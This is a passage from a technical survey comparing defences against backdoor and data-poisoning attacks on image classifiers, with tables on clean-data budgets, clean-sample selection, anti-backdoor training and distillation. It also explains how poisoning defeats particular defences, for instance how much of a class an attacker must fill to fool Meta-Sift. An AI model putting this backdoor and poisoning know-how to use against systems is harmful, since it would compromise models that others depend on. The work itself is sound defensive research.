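A network with millions of weights can fit a few dozen images in many ways, most of which make it worse on other images (overfitting). The network also forgets what it learned from the full training set, since nothing in the small set preserves it. Fewer or smaller updates limit the damage but are less likely to remove the backdoor.

Fine-pruning has the additional problem that it needs reliable activation statistics. Suppose a useful channel responds to 2% of clean images. The chance that none of n randomly chosen images activates it is 0.98ⁿ. This is practically zero for 2,500 images, 13% for 100 and 82% for ten, so a defender with ten images would usually see no difference between this channel and a dormant one. ANP also loses its signal when clean images are scarce. In *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, Chai and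 Chen (2022) perturbed the neurons of a backdoored model. The perturbed model strongly favoured the target class when there were enough clean images, but with ten its predictions were spread quite evenly over all the classes.

Methods that search for a trigger have difficulty with small clean sets because many patterns can fool a model on a few images. A pattern that works on 5,000 images has to exploit some general weakness, and a backdoor is an obvious candidate, but a pattern that works on ten may exploit only details of those ten. Training against such an ordinary adversarial perturbation can lower clean accuracy while the real trigger keeps working. This happened when Chai and Chen ran I-BAU with 200 clean images on a model with a Trojan-SQ backdoor. Clean accuracy fell from 88.3% to 75.7%, but the ASR stayed above 99%.

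More images do not always solve this, because a model can have general weaknesses that are not backdoors. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) reconstructed triggers for CIFAR-10 models with a clean-label backdoor called Narcissus. For each of the ten classes, they found a pattern that worked about 96% of the time, although only one class was the attacker's target. The target's pattern was not unusually small either, ranking sixth of ten on one network and ninth on another.

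Zeng and colleagues prove upper limits on the repaired model's error rate on unseen images that carry any pattern within the size limit. One term in those limits is

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\xi)}{2n}}$$

where ξ is the chance that the guarantee fails. At 95% confidence, this term is 0.05 for 5,000 images, 0.37 for 100 and 1.16 for ten. No error rate can exceed 1, so the theory guarantees nothing with ten images. I-BAU can still do better in practice than the guarantee, which is usually very loose for neural networks.

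### Results with 2,500 to 100 images

Zeng and colleagues tested several defences with different amounts of clean data on one CIFAR-10 model. The model had a backdoor with a watermark-like trigger called Trojan-WM. Before repair, its clean accuracy was 84.9% and its ASR was nearly 100%. Each cell shows the clean accuracy and then the ASR after repair.

| Clean images | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning | NAD | I-BAU |
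|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 78.4% / 6.5% | 81.4% / 99.6% | 46.8% / 7.1% | 82.2% / 7.0% |
| 500 | 78.2% / 25.7% | 78.1% / 85.7% | 38.5% / 9.1% | 80.1% / 5.2% |
| 100 | 84.1% / 99.9% | 73.0% / 97.8% | 36.1% / 5.8% | 76.9% / 4.0% |

In the bottom row, Neural Cleanse had the highest clean accuracy but left the backdoor completely intact, so a defender who could measure only clean accuracy would choose it. It hardly changed the model, which suggests that it found no useful trigger to train against. NAD kept removing the backdoor, but the repaired model classified less than half of clean images correctly even with 2,500 images for the repair. With 100 images, only I-BAU achieved a low ASR with a modest accuracy loss of 8 points. DeepInspect, another method that reconstructs triggers, lowered the ASR to 1.1% but lost 15 points of accuracy.

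The small budget is not the main reason fine-pruning fails in this table. Even with 5,000 clean images, it left an ASR of at least 89% for six of the seven single-target attacks that Zeng and colleagues tried. One of the six was the BadNets patch, yet Xu and colleagues used fine-pruning to remove it from nine out of ten models with only 500 images. The two teams used different networks, poisoning rates and pruning settings, so a fine-pruning result is hard to interpret without those details.

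NAD's results also depend on choices unrelated to the trigger. On the GTSRB traffic signs, it reduced clean accuracy from about 98% to between 10% and 48%, even with 5,000 clean images. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to how NAD prepares its training images, which includes flipping some of them horizontally at random. Unlike a photograph of a frog, a "turn left" sign has the wrong label once it is flipped.

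### Results with ten images

Chai and Chen extended the comparison to one image per class and added their own method, adversarial weight masking (AWM). The table shows their CIFAR-10 results on ResNet-18, averaged over five attacks. Before repair, the models averaged 88.2% clean accuracy and 99.5% ASR. Their ASR includes images that already belong to the target class, so a value near 10% means the backdoor is gone.

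| Clean images | ANP: accuracy / ASR | I-BAU: accuracy / ASR | AWM: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 85.9% / 17.3% | 85.8% / 10.6% | 86.9% / 11.4% |
| 500 | 83.5% / 20.3% | 81.2% / 16.0% | 85.2% / 10.6% |
| 200 | 83.1% / 27.4% | 78.3% / 56.8% | 84.5% / 12.1% |
| 100 | 79.4% / 23.7% | 74.1% / 78.2% | 83.4% / 11.1% |
| 50 | 72.6% / 12.8% | 63.2% / 95.3% | 78.9% / 12.0% |
| 10 | 61.9% / 36.2% | 59.2% / 95.8% | 75.1% / 9.8% |

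I-BAU removed almost every backdoor with 5,000 images, but with 50 it removed almost none and lost 25 points of clean accuracy. This contradicts the claim by Zeng and colleagues that it remains effective with 100. They tested small clean sets only on Trojan-WM, which was also the attack I-BAU handled best on ResNet-18 with 100 images. It left an attack success rate of 38.8% there, compared with 70% to 98% for the other four attacks. The poisoning rates and networks also differed between the studies. Each team was testing a rival's method against its own, so a defender can safely conclude only that I-BAU may fail with 100 images.

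ANP's ASR does not rise steadily as the clean set shrinks. It was lower with 50 images than with 100, but clean accuracy was also lower, perhaps because ANP had deleted more of the network. The individual results are also uncertain. For Trojan-WM with 100 images, Chai and Chen give ANP's ASR as 61.6% in one table and 31.6% in another.

Network size also affects how much accuracy is lost. Using 5,000 clean images, ANP reduced a small VGG network's average clean accuracy from 86.1% to 68.2%. Chai and Chen explain that deleting one neuron in a batch-normalisation layer removes a whole channel, which does more harm in a small network.

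AWM therefore weakens individual weights instead of deleting neurons. It learns a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for every weight:

$$\min_{m} \; \alpha\, L(x;\, m \odot \theta) + \beta \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_1 \le \tau} L(x+\Delta;\, m \odot \theta) + \gamma \lVert m \rVert_1$$

As in I-BAU, an inner loop finds a pattern Δ that causes errors on all the clean images. The outer loop adjusts only the mask, so it can shrink the original weights but not enlarge them or change their sign. The last term pushes mask values towards zero, which suppresses weights that contribute little to clean accuracy.

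Chai and Chen tested the parts separately. With ten images, replacing ANP's neuron deletion with weight masks reduced the average ASR from 36% to 12% and raised clean accuracy from 61% to 67%. Searching for a trigger in the image instead of perturbing the network raised clean accuracy to 76% but barely changed the ASR.

Repairing a model with AWM and ten images still lowered clean accuracy by 13 points on ResNet-18, and by 13 to 21 points on two lightweight networks designed for devices such as phones. AWM also failed to reliably remove one attack, which uses a nearly invisible trigger called l0-inv. The attack still had an ASR of 26% on ResNet-18 and 45% on the small VGG network with 50 images.

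AWM also needs a limit τ on the size of the pattern. Chai and Chen found that setting τ too high hurt clean accuracy and could make removal less reliable, because the pattern differed more from the real trigger. They recommend a value between 50 and 1,000 for CIFAR-10 images.

Reconstructive neuron pruning (Li et al., 2023) also works with a small clean set but doesn't search for a trigger. It first trains the network to misclassify the clean images. It then learns a mask over the filters that restores the correct answers, and deletes the filters that the mask suppresses.

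### The same repair on a model with no backdoor

Repairing a model might reduce its clean accuracy just as much if it never had a backdoor, though papers usually attribute the loss to removing the backdoor. In October 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed checking this by training a twin of the backdoored model with the same data order, settings and random seed but without the poison. They apply the identical defence to both models and measure how much accuracy the twin loses. They call this loss the tare, after the container weight subtracted when weighing something.

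Xu and colleagues ran this test on BackdoorBench's BadNets models, using 11 random seeds. BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins' training sets contained up to ten poisoned images. The team used only twins with an attack success rate below 5%. Every method in the table removed the backdoor for all 11 seeds.

| Defence | Accuracy lost by the backdoored model | Accuracy lost by the twin |
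|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 points | 0.13 points |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

I-BAU lowered the twin's accuracy more than the backdoored model's, so the backdoored model's loss cannot be due simply to removing the backdoor. Subtracting the twin's loss from the backdoored model's doesn't isolate the effect of removal either, because the backdoored models started about 2 points below their twins and some defences bring models to a similar final accuracy wherever they start. Xu and colleagues therefore report both losses without using one to correct the other.

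The twin's loss matters to anyone who repairs downloaded models as a precaution, since most of those models may be clean. If a model has a backdoor with probability p, the expected loss is

$$(1-p) \times \text{loss on a clean model} + p \times \text{loss on a backdoored model}$$

At p = 5%, this is 0.17 points for fine-tuning, 0.99 for fine-pruning and 5.6 for I-BAU. On these figures, fine-pruning loses fewer points overall than fine-tuning only if p is above about 43%, although it loses fewer on the backdoored models alone.

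ANP's reported results are better than a real defender could expect. BackdoorBench chooses ANP's pruning threshold using the ASR on test images, which requires the trigger. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that does not depend on the ASR, the twin's loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. In their own experiments with a 5% clean set, they pruned as much as they could without losing more than two points of accuracy on the defender's data. This removed the backdoor from only 3 of 14 models.

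The twins also revealed an error in how people read BackdoorBench's results. For three of its 16 attacks, including WaNet, the training settings schedule the first learning-rate reduction for epoch 100, but training ends at epoch 100, so the reduction never happens and the models are under-trained. Fine-tuning raises their accuracy because it completes their training, but the gain looks like a benefit of the defence itself.

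Xu and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule to test this explanation. On WaNet's twins, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD had raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. With a schedule that does reduce the learning rate, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. Giving the BadNets twins the faulty schedule turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08. Of 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, two relied on the under-trained models to claim that their method did not reduce accuracy.

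### How the budget changes the cost

Xu and colleagues then varied the amount of clean data from 1% to 100% of the training set, using ten pairs of CIFAR-10 models. Each pair had one model with a BadNets backdoor and a twin, this time trained without poisoned images. Fine-pruning deleted 30% of the channels, and fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.02. The table shows accuracy for the twins and backdoor removal for the backdoored models.

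| Clean budget | Images | Fine-pruning: points lost | Fine-pruning: backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: points lost | Fine-tuning: backdoors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 3.79 | 9 of 10 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 3.19 | 10 of 10 | 0.57 | 1 of 10 |
| 2.5% | 1,250 | 2.88 | 10 of 10 | 0.67 | 1 of 10 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1.72 | 9 of 9 | 1.06 | 1 of 10 |
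| 20% | 10,000 | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Fine-pruning always deletes the same share of the network, then retrains on the clean set to repair the damage. A smaller set leaves more of the damage unrepaired. The last row is only a reference point, because a defender with a clean copy of the entire training set could train a new model instead.

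With fine-tuning, by contrast, the loss of accuracy grows up to a 10% budget and then shrinks. Xu and colleagues ran ten passes over the clean set at every budget, so a larger set also meant more updates. With 500 images, fine-tuning changed the model little, so accuracy fell little, but none of the backdoors were removed. With larger budgets, the extra updates reduced accuracy until the clean set became large enough to resemble the full training data.

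The number of updates also complicates the fine-pruning results. At a 1% budget, the model got a hundredth of the training it got at 100%, so the sweep does not show how much of the 3.79 points came from too few images and how much from too little training. A separate test at a 5% budget suggests that extra training would not recover all of it. When Xu and colleagues switched their fine-tuning and fine-pruning runs to BackdoorBench's schedule of 100 passes, the twins' average loss fell only from 2.49 to 2.24 points, a difference within the margin of error.

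Accuracy losses are therefore not comparable between papers that don't report how many clean images they used. On models without any backdoor, fine-pruning lost 0.3 points with 50,000 clean images and 3.8 points with 500, so two papers could report both losses for the same method. The losses that five defence papers gave as their headline results ranged from 0.2 to 3.6 points, and fine-pruning covered nearly that whole range when only the number of clean images changed. A comparison also needs the number of training passes and the share of backdoors removed, since fine-tuning lost the least accuracy in the sweep when it removed backdoors least effectively.

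Xu and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary model compression, where the goal of pruning is a smaller network. When they pruned 60% of a clean ResNet-18 and retrained it on 1% of the data, it lost 27.8 points of accuracy. It lost 12.3 points with 5% of the data and 1.1 points with all of it.

They did not find this effect in a language model with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a version without a backdoor on 250 to 4,000 clean examples lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 7.5 to 14.4 points, with no trend across set sizes. The experiment used only one pair of models, and training was unstable in two of the ten runs, so it neither confirms nor rules out a similar effect.

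### A comparison at a 5% budget

In January 2026, Arazzi and Nocera tested five removal methods with the same clean set, 5% of the training data, and averaged the results over four image datasets and several types of network. Their own method, LoRAcle, identifies the likely target class and reconstructs a trigger for it. It then keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on to the network, called a low-rank adapter, to classify images with that trigger correctly.

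| Method | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 54.6% | 8.3% |
| NAD | 64.5% | 12.7% |
| Fine-pruning | 72.6% | 32.6% |
| ANP | 76.9% | 32.2% |
| LoRAcle | 78.2% | 19.9% |

I-BAU and NAD had the lowest ASR, but the repaired models were far less accurate. But the methods were not all compared under the same conditions. I-BAU and NAD ran on only two of the four network types. For the other three methods, Arazzi and Nocera kept the version of the model with the lowest ASR among those that had lost no more than 5 points of clean accuracy. They do not mention applying this rule to I-BAU or NAD, and without it nothing would have limited the loss of accuracy. A real defender could not apply the rule, because it requires measuring the ASR. The LoRAcle results also cover only the models whose target class it had identified correctly.

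The same caution applies to the test on clean models. Arazzi and Nocera report that I-BAU and NAD lowered the accuracy of CIFAR-10 models without a backdoor by 20 to 31 points on average. In the BackdoorBench tests by Xu and colleagues, I-BAU lowered the accuracy of clean models by 5.7 points and NAD by only 0.33. Using a 5% clean set therefore does not by itself explain the larger drops, and the settings and stopping rule probably matter at least as much.

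LoRAcle leaves a model unchanged when its two tests for the target class disagree, which avoids some unnecessary damage. It still tried to repair 12 of 48 clean models, which lost 2.7 points on average. On the datasets with ten classes, it tried to repair 42% of the clean models.

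## Finding clean samples in an untrusted dataset

A defender who has only an untrusted dataset can select a small, probably clean subset for a defence that needs clean data, or train on the whole dataset in a way that stops the backdoor from forming. The subset is only useful if almost none of it is poisoned.

### How pure a clean set has to be

In their paper on Meta-Sift, a method for selecting clean samples, Zeng and colleagues added poisoned samples to the clean sets of five defences. They tested four of the defences against the BadNets patch and the fifth, MW-Net, by training on a dataset in which 20% of the labels were randomly wrong.

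| Defence | Clean set | Result with a pure set | Poisoned samples added | Result with those samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 CIFAR-10 images | Catches 99.95% of poisoned samples | 1 | Catches 3.11% |
| MNTD, which detects backdoored models | 1,000 MNIST images | AUROC 0.999 | 10 | AUROC 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 GTSRB images | ASR 18.83% | 30 | ASR 62.67% |
| I-BAU | 1,000 GTSRB images | ASR 12.58% | 8 | ASR 81.82% |
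| MW-Net | 100 CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy 91.18% | 20 (wrong labels) | Accuracy 81.84% |

The frequency detector looks for unusual patterns in an image's frequencies. With one poisoned image in 100, it caught far fewer poisoned samples than flagging half of all samples at random would have. For I-BAU, 8 poisoned images in 1,000 were enough to restore most of the original attack success rate of 97.4%. Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU is more sensitive to poisoned images than Neural Cleanse because it adds its reconstructed pattern to fewer images when retraining, so a few poisoned images can outweigh them.

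MW-Net coped better. With a fifth of its trusted labels wrong, its accuracy was still well above the 70.0% achieved without a defence. Random wrong labels pull the model in different directions, whereas poisoned samples all reinforce the same link between the trigger and the target class. The study reports only one level of contamination for each defence, so even fewer poisoned samples might do serious harm.

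A random subset is far from pure enough. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, 1,000 images drawn at random will contain about ten poisoned ones. When Zeng and colleagues gave I-BAU random subsets of the poisoned training data, the repair had almost no effect, leaving an ASR of 93% to 99% for five triggers.

### What human inspectors miss

Zeng and colleagues tested whether people could find clean samples by looking through the images by hand. They recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each set contained 100 poisoned images, with a different attack used for each set. Three people inspected each set, and nobody inspected more than one. The inspectors saw every image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

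The inspectors missed about 8% of the poisoned samples when the attack changed only labels, and about 11% when it changed both the label and the image. When the attack changed only the image, they missed over 86%. Rejecting 100 images at random would miss 90%. They also rejected 9.13% of the clean images.

Suppose one inspector with these error rates checks 1,000 images, 100 of which have both a trigger and a false label. The accepted set would contain

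$$\frac{100 \times 0.108}{100 \times 0.108 + 900 \times (1 - 0.0913)} = \frac{10.8}{10.8 + 817.8} \approx 1.3\%$$

poisoned images. That is more than the 0.8% at which I-BAU failed, although the I-BAU test used traffic signs, so the comparison is only rough. For an attack that changes only the image, the accepted set would be about 9.5% poisoned, hardly better than the original 10%.

A second inspector could help against false labels. If the two made mistakes independently and the defender kept only images that both accepted, about one poisoned image would remain among 744. But people probably tend to miss the same subtle triggers. Even with independent mistakes, an attack that changes only the image would leave the set about 9% poisoned. The experiment used only CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, so the results may not hold for larger images.

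### Filters that do worse than chance

Zeng and colleagues also tried five automated filters that need no clean data. Each filter gives every image a suspicion score, and the defender keeps the 100 least suspicious images in each class. They tested each filter against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. In 25 of the 60 filter-attack combinations, the selected set contained more poisoned samples than a random selection would, and only one combination produced a completely clean set.

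The worst failure came from a filter that uses model inversion to reconstruct a typical image for each class, then keeps the images closest to that reconstruction. When the Narcissus attack poisoned 10% of the target class, every image the filter selected from that class was poisoned. The reconstruction came from a model trained on the poisoned data, so it probably contained the trigger's features.

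Another filter rejects images that the model learns unusually quickly, a common sign of a backdoor. Images with random wrong labels are hard to learn, so this filter kept them. When 20% of the labels were wrong, about 90% of the images it kept were mislabelled. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which of these filters to trust.

### How Meta-Sift splits the dataset

A model trained only on clean samples predicts poisoned ones badly. It has never learned that a yellow square means "speed limit", so a stop sign with a yellow square and that label gives it a large error, or loss. Meta-Sift therefore looks for a way to divide the dataset in two so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other:

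$$\max_{B} \sum_{z \notin B} L\big(\theta^*(B), z\big), \qquad \theta^*(B) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z)$$

B is the part used for training, θ*(B) is the model trained on it, and L is the loss on a sample z. This is a bilevel problem because scoring each candidate split requires first training a model.

A model trained only on poisoned samples would also do badly on clean ones, so a high loss isn't enough to identify the clean part. Meta-Sift resolves this by assuming that fewer than half of the samples are poisoned and requiring B to contain at least half of the dataset. It also requires B to contain the same number of samples from each class.

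Testing every possible split would be impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 instead. A higher weight means that the sample more likely belongs in B. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset for one pass, counting every sample equally.
2. Go through the data once more in small batches. A second, much smaller network assigns each sample a weight based on its loss. For each batch, make a trial update of the classifier with these weights, adjust the small network to increase the loss on low-weight samples, and then update the classifier with the new weights.
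3. Repeat the first two steps with different random seeds to get several pairs of networks, five in the main experiments.
4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur the images, let each pair weight a different altered version, and average the weights. Keep the images with the highest averages in each class.

The small network starts by giving every sample a high weight, and training stops after one pass, so most weights stay high. This replaces an explicit rule that B must contain at least half of the data.

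The repetitions and random changes greatly increase the number of clean images the networks can select. On CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch, one pair of networks could select up to 1,550 images before including any poisoned ones, five pairs could select 5,170, and ten pairs could select 5,330. Without the random changes to the images, the limit was 280.

### How well the selected set works

Zeng and colleagues selected 1,000 images at a time from CIFAR-10, GTSRB, a dataset of celebrity faces and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. None of the sets contained a poisoned sample under any attack in the comparison. The CIFAR-10 sets were still clean when 40% of the target class was poisoned. Selection took about eight minutes on CIFAR-10, whereas three of the five filters first needed a fully trained model, which took 90 minutes to train.

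When I-BAU used 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected from GTSRB, it reduced the ASR to between 4.5% and 10.7% for five triggers, compared with 5.3% to 18.8% when it used randomly chosen clean images. Zeng and colleagues report only the ASR for these repairs, so the effect on clean accuracy is unclear. Meta-Sift favours images that keep a high weight when altered. These are probably easy, typical examples, so measuring the repaired model's accuracy on them may give too high a figure.

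Meta-Sift becomes less reliable as it selects more samples. On GTSRB, it could select about 4,000 clean images when the attack changed only labels. With Narcissus, which changes only the images, its precision began to fall after about 2,000. Zeng and colleagues conclude that it can safely select about 5% of a dataset. This is about as much clean data as is usually used to repair a model, but too little to train a good one from scratch.

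The assumption about the poisoning rate has to hold within each class, which makes it easier to violate. Zeng and colleagues consider it hard to poison a majority of a dataset, and point out that an attacker would have to control 200 million image-text pairs to do this to CLIP. But an attacker with a single target class needs to fill only half of that class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, so adding 5,000 poisoned images relabelled from other classes is enough. This is a poisoning rate of 10%, which is common in experiments. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 images per class, a rate of 1% is enough. When half of the samples in the affected classes were poisoned, 12% to 32% of the images that Meta-Sift selected from those classes were also poisoned.

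Zeng and colleagues tried to defeat their own method, Meta-Sift, by adding noise to the poisoned images. One version of the noise made a clean model predict the attacker's labels with almost no loss, and another made a trained Meta-Sift assign the images high weights. When they ran Meta-Sift again on the altered dataset, it still selected 1,000 clean images. However, the noise damaged some of the attacks. The ASR of Narcissus fell from 100% to below 10%, so only the BadNets version, with an ASR of about 90%, still worked as a backdoor. An attack designed to get past the selection and keep its trigger effective would be a harder test.

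### Anti-backdoor learning

Other methods train on the whole dataset without first collecting a clean set. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) make use of how quickly a model learns a backdoor. They trained models on CIFAR-10 data poisoned with nine attacks. For six of these, the average loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two passes through the data, while the loss on clean samples fell much more slowly.

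Their method, ABL, exaggerates this difference. During the first 20 passes, it trains on

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma) \cdot \ell$$

where ℓ is the loss on a sample and γ is a threshold of 0.5. If a sample's loss falls below 0.5, training pushes it back up. Clean samples stay near the threshold, but the model learns most poisoned samples so quickly that their losses fall below it anyway. With a BadNets patch on 10% of CIFAR-10, the 1% of samples with the lowest losses were all poisoned. Without the threshold, only 26% of them were.

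ABL isolates this 1%, then trains on the full dataset for 60 passes to improve accuracy. In the final 20 passes, it reduces the loss on the remaining samples while increasing it on the isolated ones. This last stage breaks the link between the trigger and the target class, even though most poisoned samples are still in the training set. Discarding the isolated 1% and retraining left the attack success rate at 100%, whereas ABL reduced it to 3%.

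Li and colleagues report that ABL had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 7.7% and a clean accuracy of 84.8% over ten attacks on CIFAR-10. NAD, which had a 5% clean set, averaged an ASR of 20.4% and a clean accuracy of 80.4%. A model trained on clean data reached 89.1% accuracy, although the paper describes ABL's accuracy as equal to that of such a model. ABL was about as accurate as the undefended backdoored models, which averaged 83.6%. Those models trained without the random image changes that ABL used in its middle stage, so ABL's small gain may not come from removing the backdoor. On a dataset with no poison, ABL lowered accuracy by between 0.7 and 1.6 points.

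ABL is less effective when the trigger blends into the image. The Blend attack, which overlays a faint second image, still had an ASR of 16% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on GTSRB, perhaps because clean images can contain similar patterns. The highest ASR in these tests was 30%, for an attack that combines existing image features instead of adding a fixed pattern. ABL still worked at poisoning rates up to 50%, but at 70% the ASR was 62% for Blend and 69% for a trigger that varies between images. Li and colleagues mention that an attacker could also try to make the poisoned samples slower to learn, but they leave this for future work.

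### Training without labels first

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) introduce a three-stage method called DBD in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*. The first stage trains the network's feature extractor by self-supervised learning, which uses the images without their labels, so the model cannot link a trigger to a target label. This stage also makes heavy random changes to the images, which damage the trigger. As a result, a triggered picture of a ship usually ends up near other pictures of ships in the feature space, whereas ordinary training with labels would group the triggered images together.

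DBD then freezes the feature extractor and trains only the final classification layers, using all the labels. An image of a ship that contains the trigger and is labelled "dog" now looks like an ordinary labelling mistake and has a high loss. The defender sets a percentage and keeps that share of the dataset, the samples with the lowest losses, as credible. In the third stage, DBD removes the labels from the other samples and fine-tunes the whole network on both groups. Fine-tuning recovers accuracy that the frozen extractor would lose, and still uses the images with doubtful labels.

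Low-loss samples are probably clean in DBD, because the features contain little information about the trigger, but probably poisoned in ABL, where the network can learn the trigger. A defender who sorts samples by loss without considering how the model was trained could therefore mistake poisoned samples for clean ones, or the reverse.

The sorting step may miss clean-label attacks. A poisoned dog image correctly labelled "dog" lies near other dogs, so its loss should not look suspicious. Huang and colleagues found that the features of such samples follow the true class after self-supervised training. DBD must then rely on its self-supervised stage to keep the trigger out of the features, and the network could still learn the trigger during the final fine-tuning if enough of these samples count as credible. Huang and colleagues also leave out attacks designed for self-supervised learning.

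### Mellivora Capensis

*Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates poisoned samples from clean ones by making the backdoor stronger. It first trains a model on the poisoned dataset, then replaces a random patch of each image with a pattern designed to disrupt the prediction and measures how much the prediction changes. The change is usually smaller for poisoned samples because the trigger dominates the prediction.

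The method treats the samples that change most as clean and trains the model to misclassify them, while still training it on the rest as usual. After several rounds, the model has lost most of its ability to do the ordinary task but still responds to the trigger. The defender then treats the samples whose labels the model no longer predicts as clean and trains a new model on them. The defender can also use the new model to relabel the rejected samples and then fine-tune it on the full dataset.

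Pu and colleagues compared this with ABL on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%. The table shows the ASR.

| Attack | No defence | ABL | Mellivora Capensis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: small patch | 95.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Blend: faint second image | 99.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| SIG: faint wave pattern, correct labels | 95.4% | 48.4% | 2.6% |
| WaNet: slight warp | 51.3% | 88.6% | 0.0% |
| PhysicalBA: patch that varies in place and look | 100.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
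| TaCT: trigger for one source class | 63.2% | 48.0% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive Blend | 53.3% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive Patch | 37.3% | 99.3% | 0.0% |

In the experiments by Pu and colleagues, ABL made two of the attacks more successful than they were without a defence. They suggest that ABL can isolate clean samples by mistake if the model has not yet learned the backdoor. Against SIG, ABL left an attack success rate of 48.4%, compared with 0.1% in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Pu and colleagues used a different network, a lower poisoning rate and a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Each group kept its settings fixed across attacks, which Pu and colleagues did because a real defender would not know which attack to tune for.

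Before relabelling, Mellivora Capensis lowered average clean accuracy over the first five attacks in the table from 87.1% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 9,469 training images, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 70.2%. Pu and colleagues attribute this drop to the small dataset, which leaves little to train on after the method rejects some samples. But fine-tuning on reserved clean images, which rejects nothing, lowered accuracy to 68.1% in the same experiment, so the training settings may be partly responsible.

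The many attack success rates (ASRs) of exactly 0.0% also need independent confirmation. On an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 dataset, the method gave an ASR of 0.66%, which Pu and colleagues attribute to ordinary mistakes. Similar mistakes should sometimes occur after training on poisoned data too.

Apart from that clean dataset, they tested only poisoning rates from 5% to 20%. Their theoretical argument for why poisoned samples resist disruption applies as the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean ones, so it gives little reason to expect the same resistance at lower rates. Li and colleagues found that four of six attacks on CIFAR-10 had an attack success rate of nearly 100% with only 0.5% of the data poisoned.

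## Using unlabelled data and live inputs

Someone who downloads a finished model has no training set to inspect, but can usually get unlabelled images by collecting them or saving the inputs the model receives in use. Labels are harder to get, because a person has to look at every image, and for something like a medical scan that person has to be an expert.

The suspect model can supply the labels instead. A CIFAR-10 model with 92.7% clean accuracy would mislabel about 180 of 2,500 clean images, but it already makes those mistakes, so training on them adds little harm. If an image contains the trigger, however, the model gives it the attacker's target label, and training on it teaches the backdoor again. With the trigger on 1% of the 2,500 images and an attack success rate of 97%, about 24 images, or just under 1%, would get the target label. Zeng and colleagues found that contaminating 0.8%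 of I-BAU's clean set restored most of the backdoor.

Distillation on poisoned images can give a student model a backdoor even when its teacher is clean. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes an attack that adds triggers to images and also alters them so that the clean teacher assigns them the target class. The attack worked with 10% of the distillation data poisoned. A defender who collects images from the web therefore has to consider where they came from, even without using anyone's labels.

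### Distilling into a partly reset copy

The method by Pang and colleagues has three steps:

1. Copy the suspect model. The original becomes the teacher and the copy becomes the student.
2. Replace some of the student's weights with random values, mostly in the later layers. In a ResNet-18, the method resets 1% of the first layer, then 1%, 3%, 9% and 27% in successive pairs of blocks, and 10% of the final layer. This comes to about a fifth of all the weights.
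3. Show both networks the same clean images, and train the student for 100 passes to match the teacher's class probabilities.

The third step minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_T^{\text{student}}\big), \qquad p_T[k] = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where z_k is a network's raw score for class k, and the KL divergence D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. A higher temperature T evens out the probabilities, so the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher found plausible.

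Clean images do not activate the backdoor, so the teacher's outputs on them contain no backdoor behaviour for the student to copy. The reset is essential because an exact copy of the teacher would start with zero error, so training would change nothing and the backdoor would remain.

Early layers detect simple features that every class needs, so resetting too much of them lowers clean accuracy. When Pang and colleagues reversed the schedule and reset mainly the early layers, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 86.3%, compared with 91.6% for the normal schedule. Resetting the same share of every layer gave 91.4%, only slightly worse than the normal schedule.

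### Results against methods that use labels

Pang and colleagues tested six attacks, with 14 backdoored models for each. Every defence got 2,500 clean images, and the competing methods also got the correct labels. The table shows clean accuracy and then ASR for five of the six competing methods, averaged over the attacks.

| Method | Labels | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 92.7% / 97.2% | 97.9% / 97.5% |
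| Fine-tuning | Yes | 92.0% / 21.3% | 99.8% / 54.9% |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | 92.3% / 22.6% | 99.7% / 51.8% |
| NAD | Yes | 91.8% / 11.3% | 99.8% / 31.8% |
| ANP | Yes | 90.1% / 1.6% | 95.8% / 16.3% |
| I-BAU | Yes | 91.2% / 10.5% | 99.8% / 5.3% |
| Unlabelled distillation | No | 91.6% / 3.7% | 97.1% / 0.5% |
| Unlabelled distillation, 5,000 images | No | 92.1% / 4.9% | 98.2% / 1.3% |

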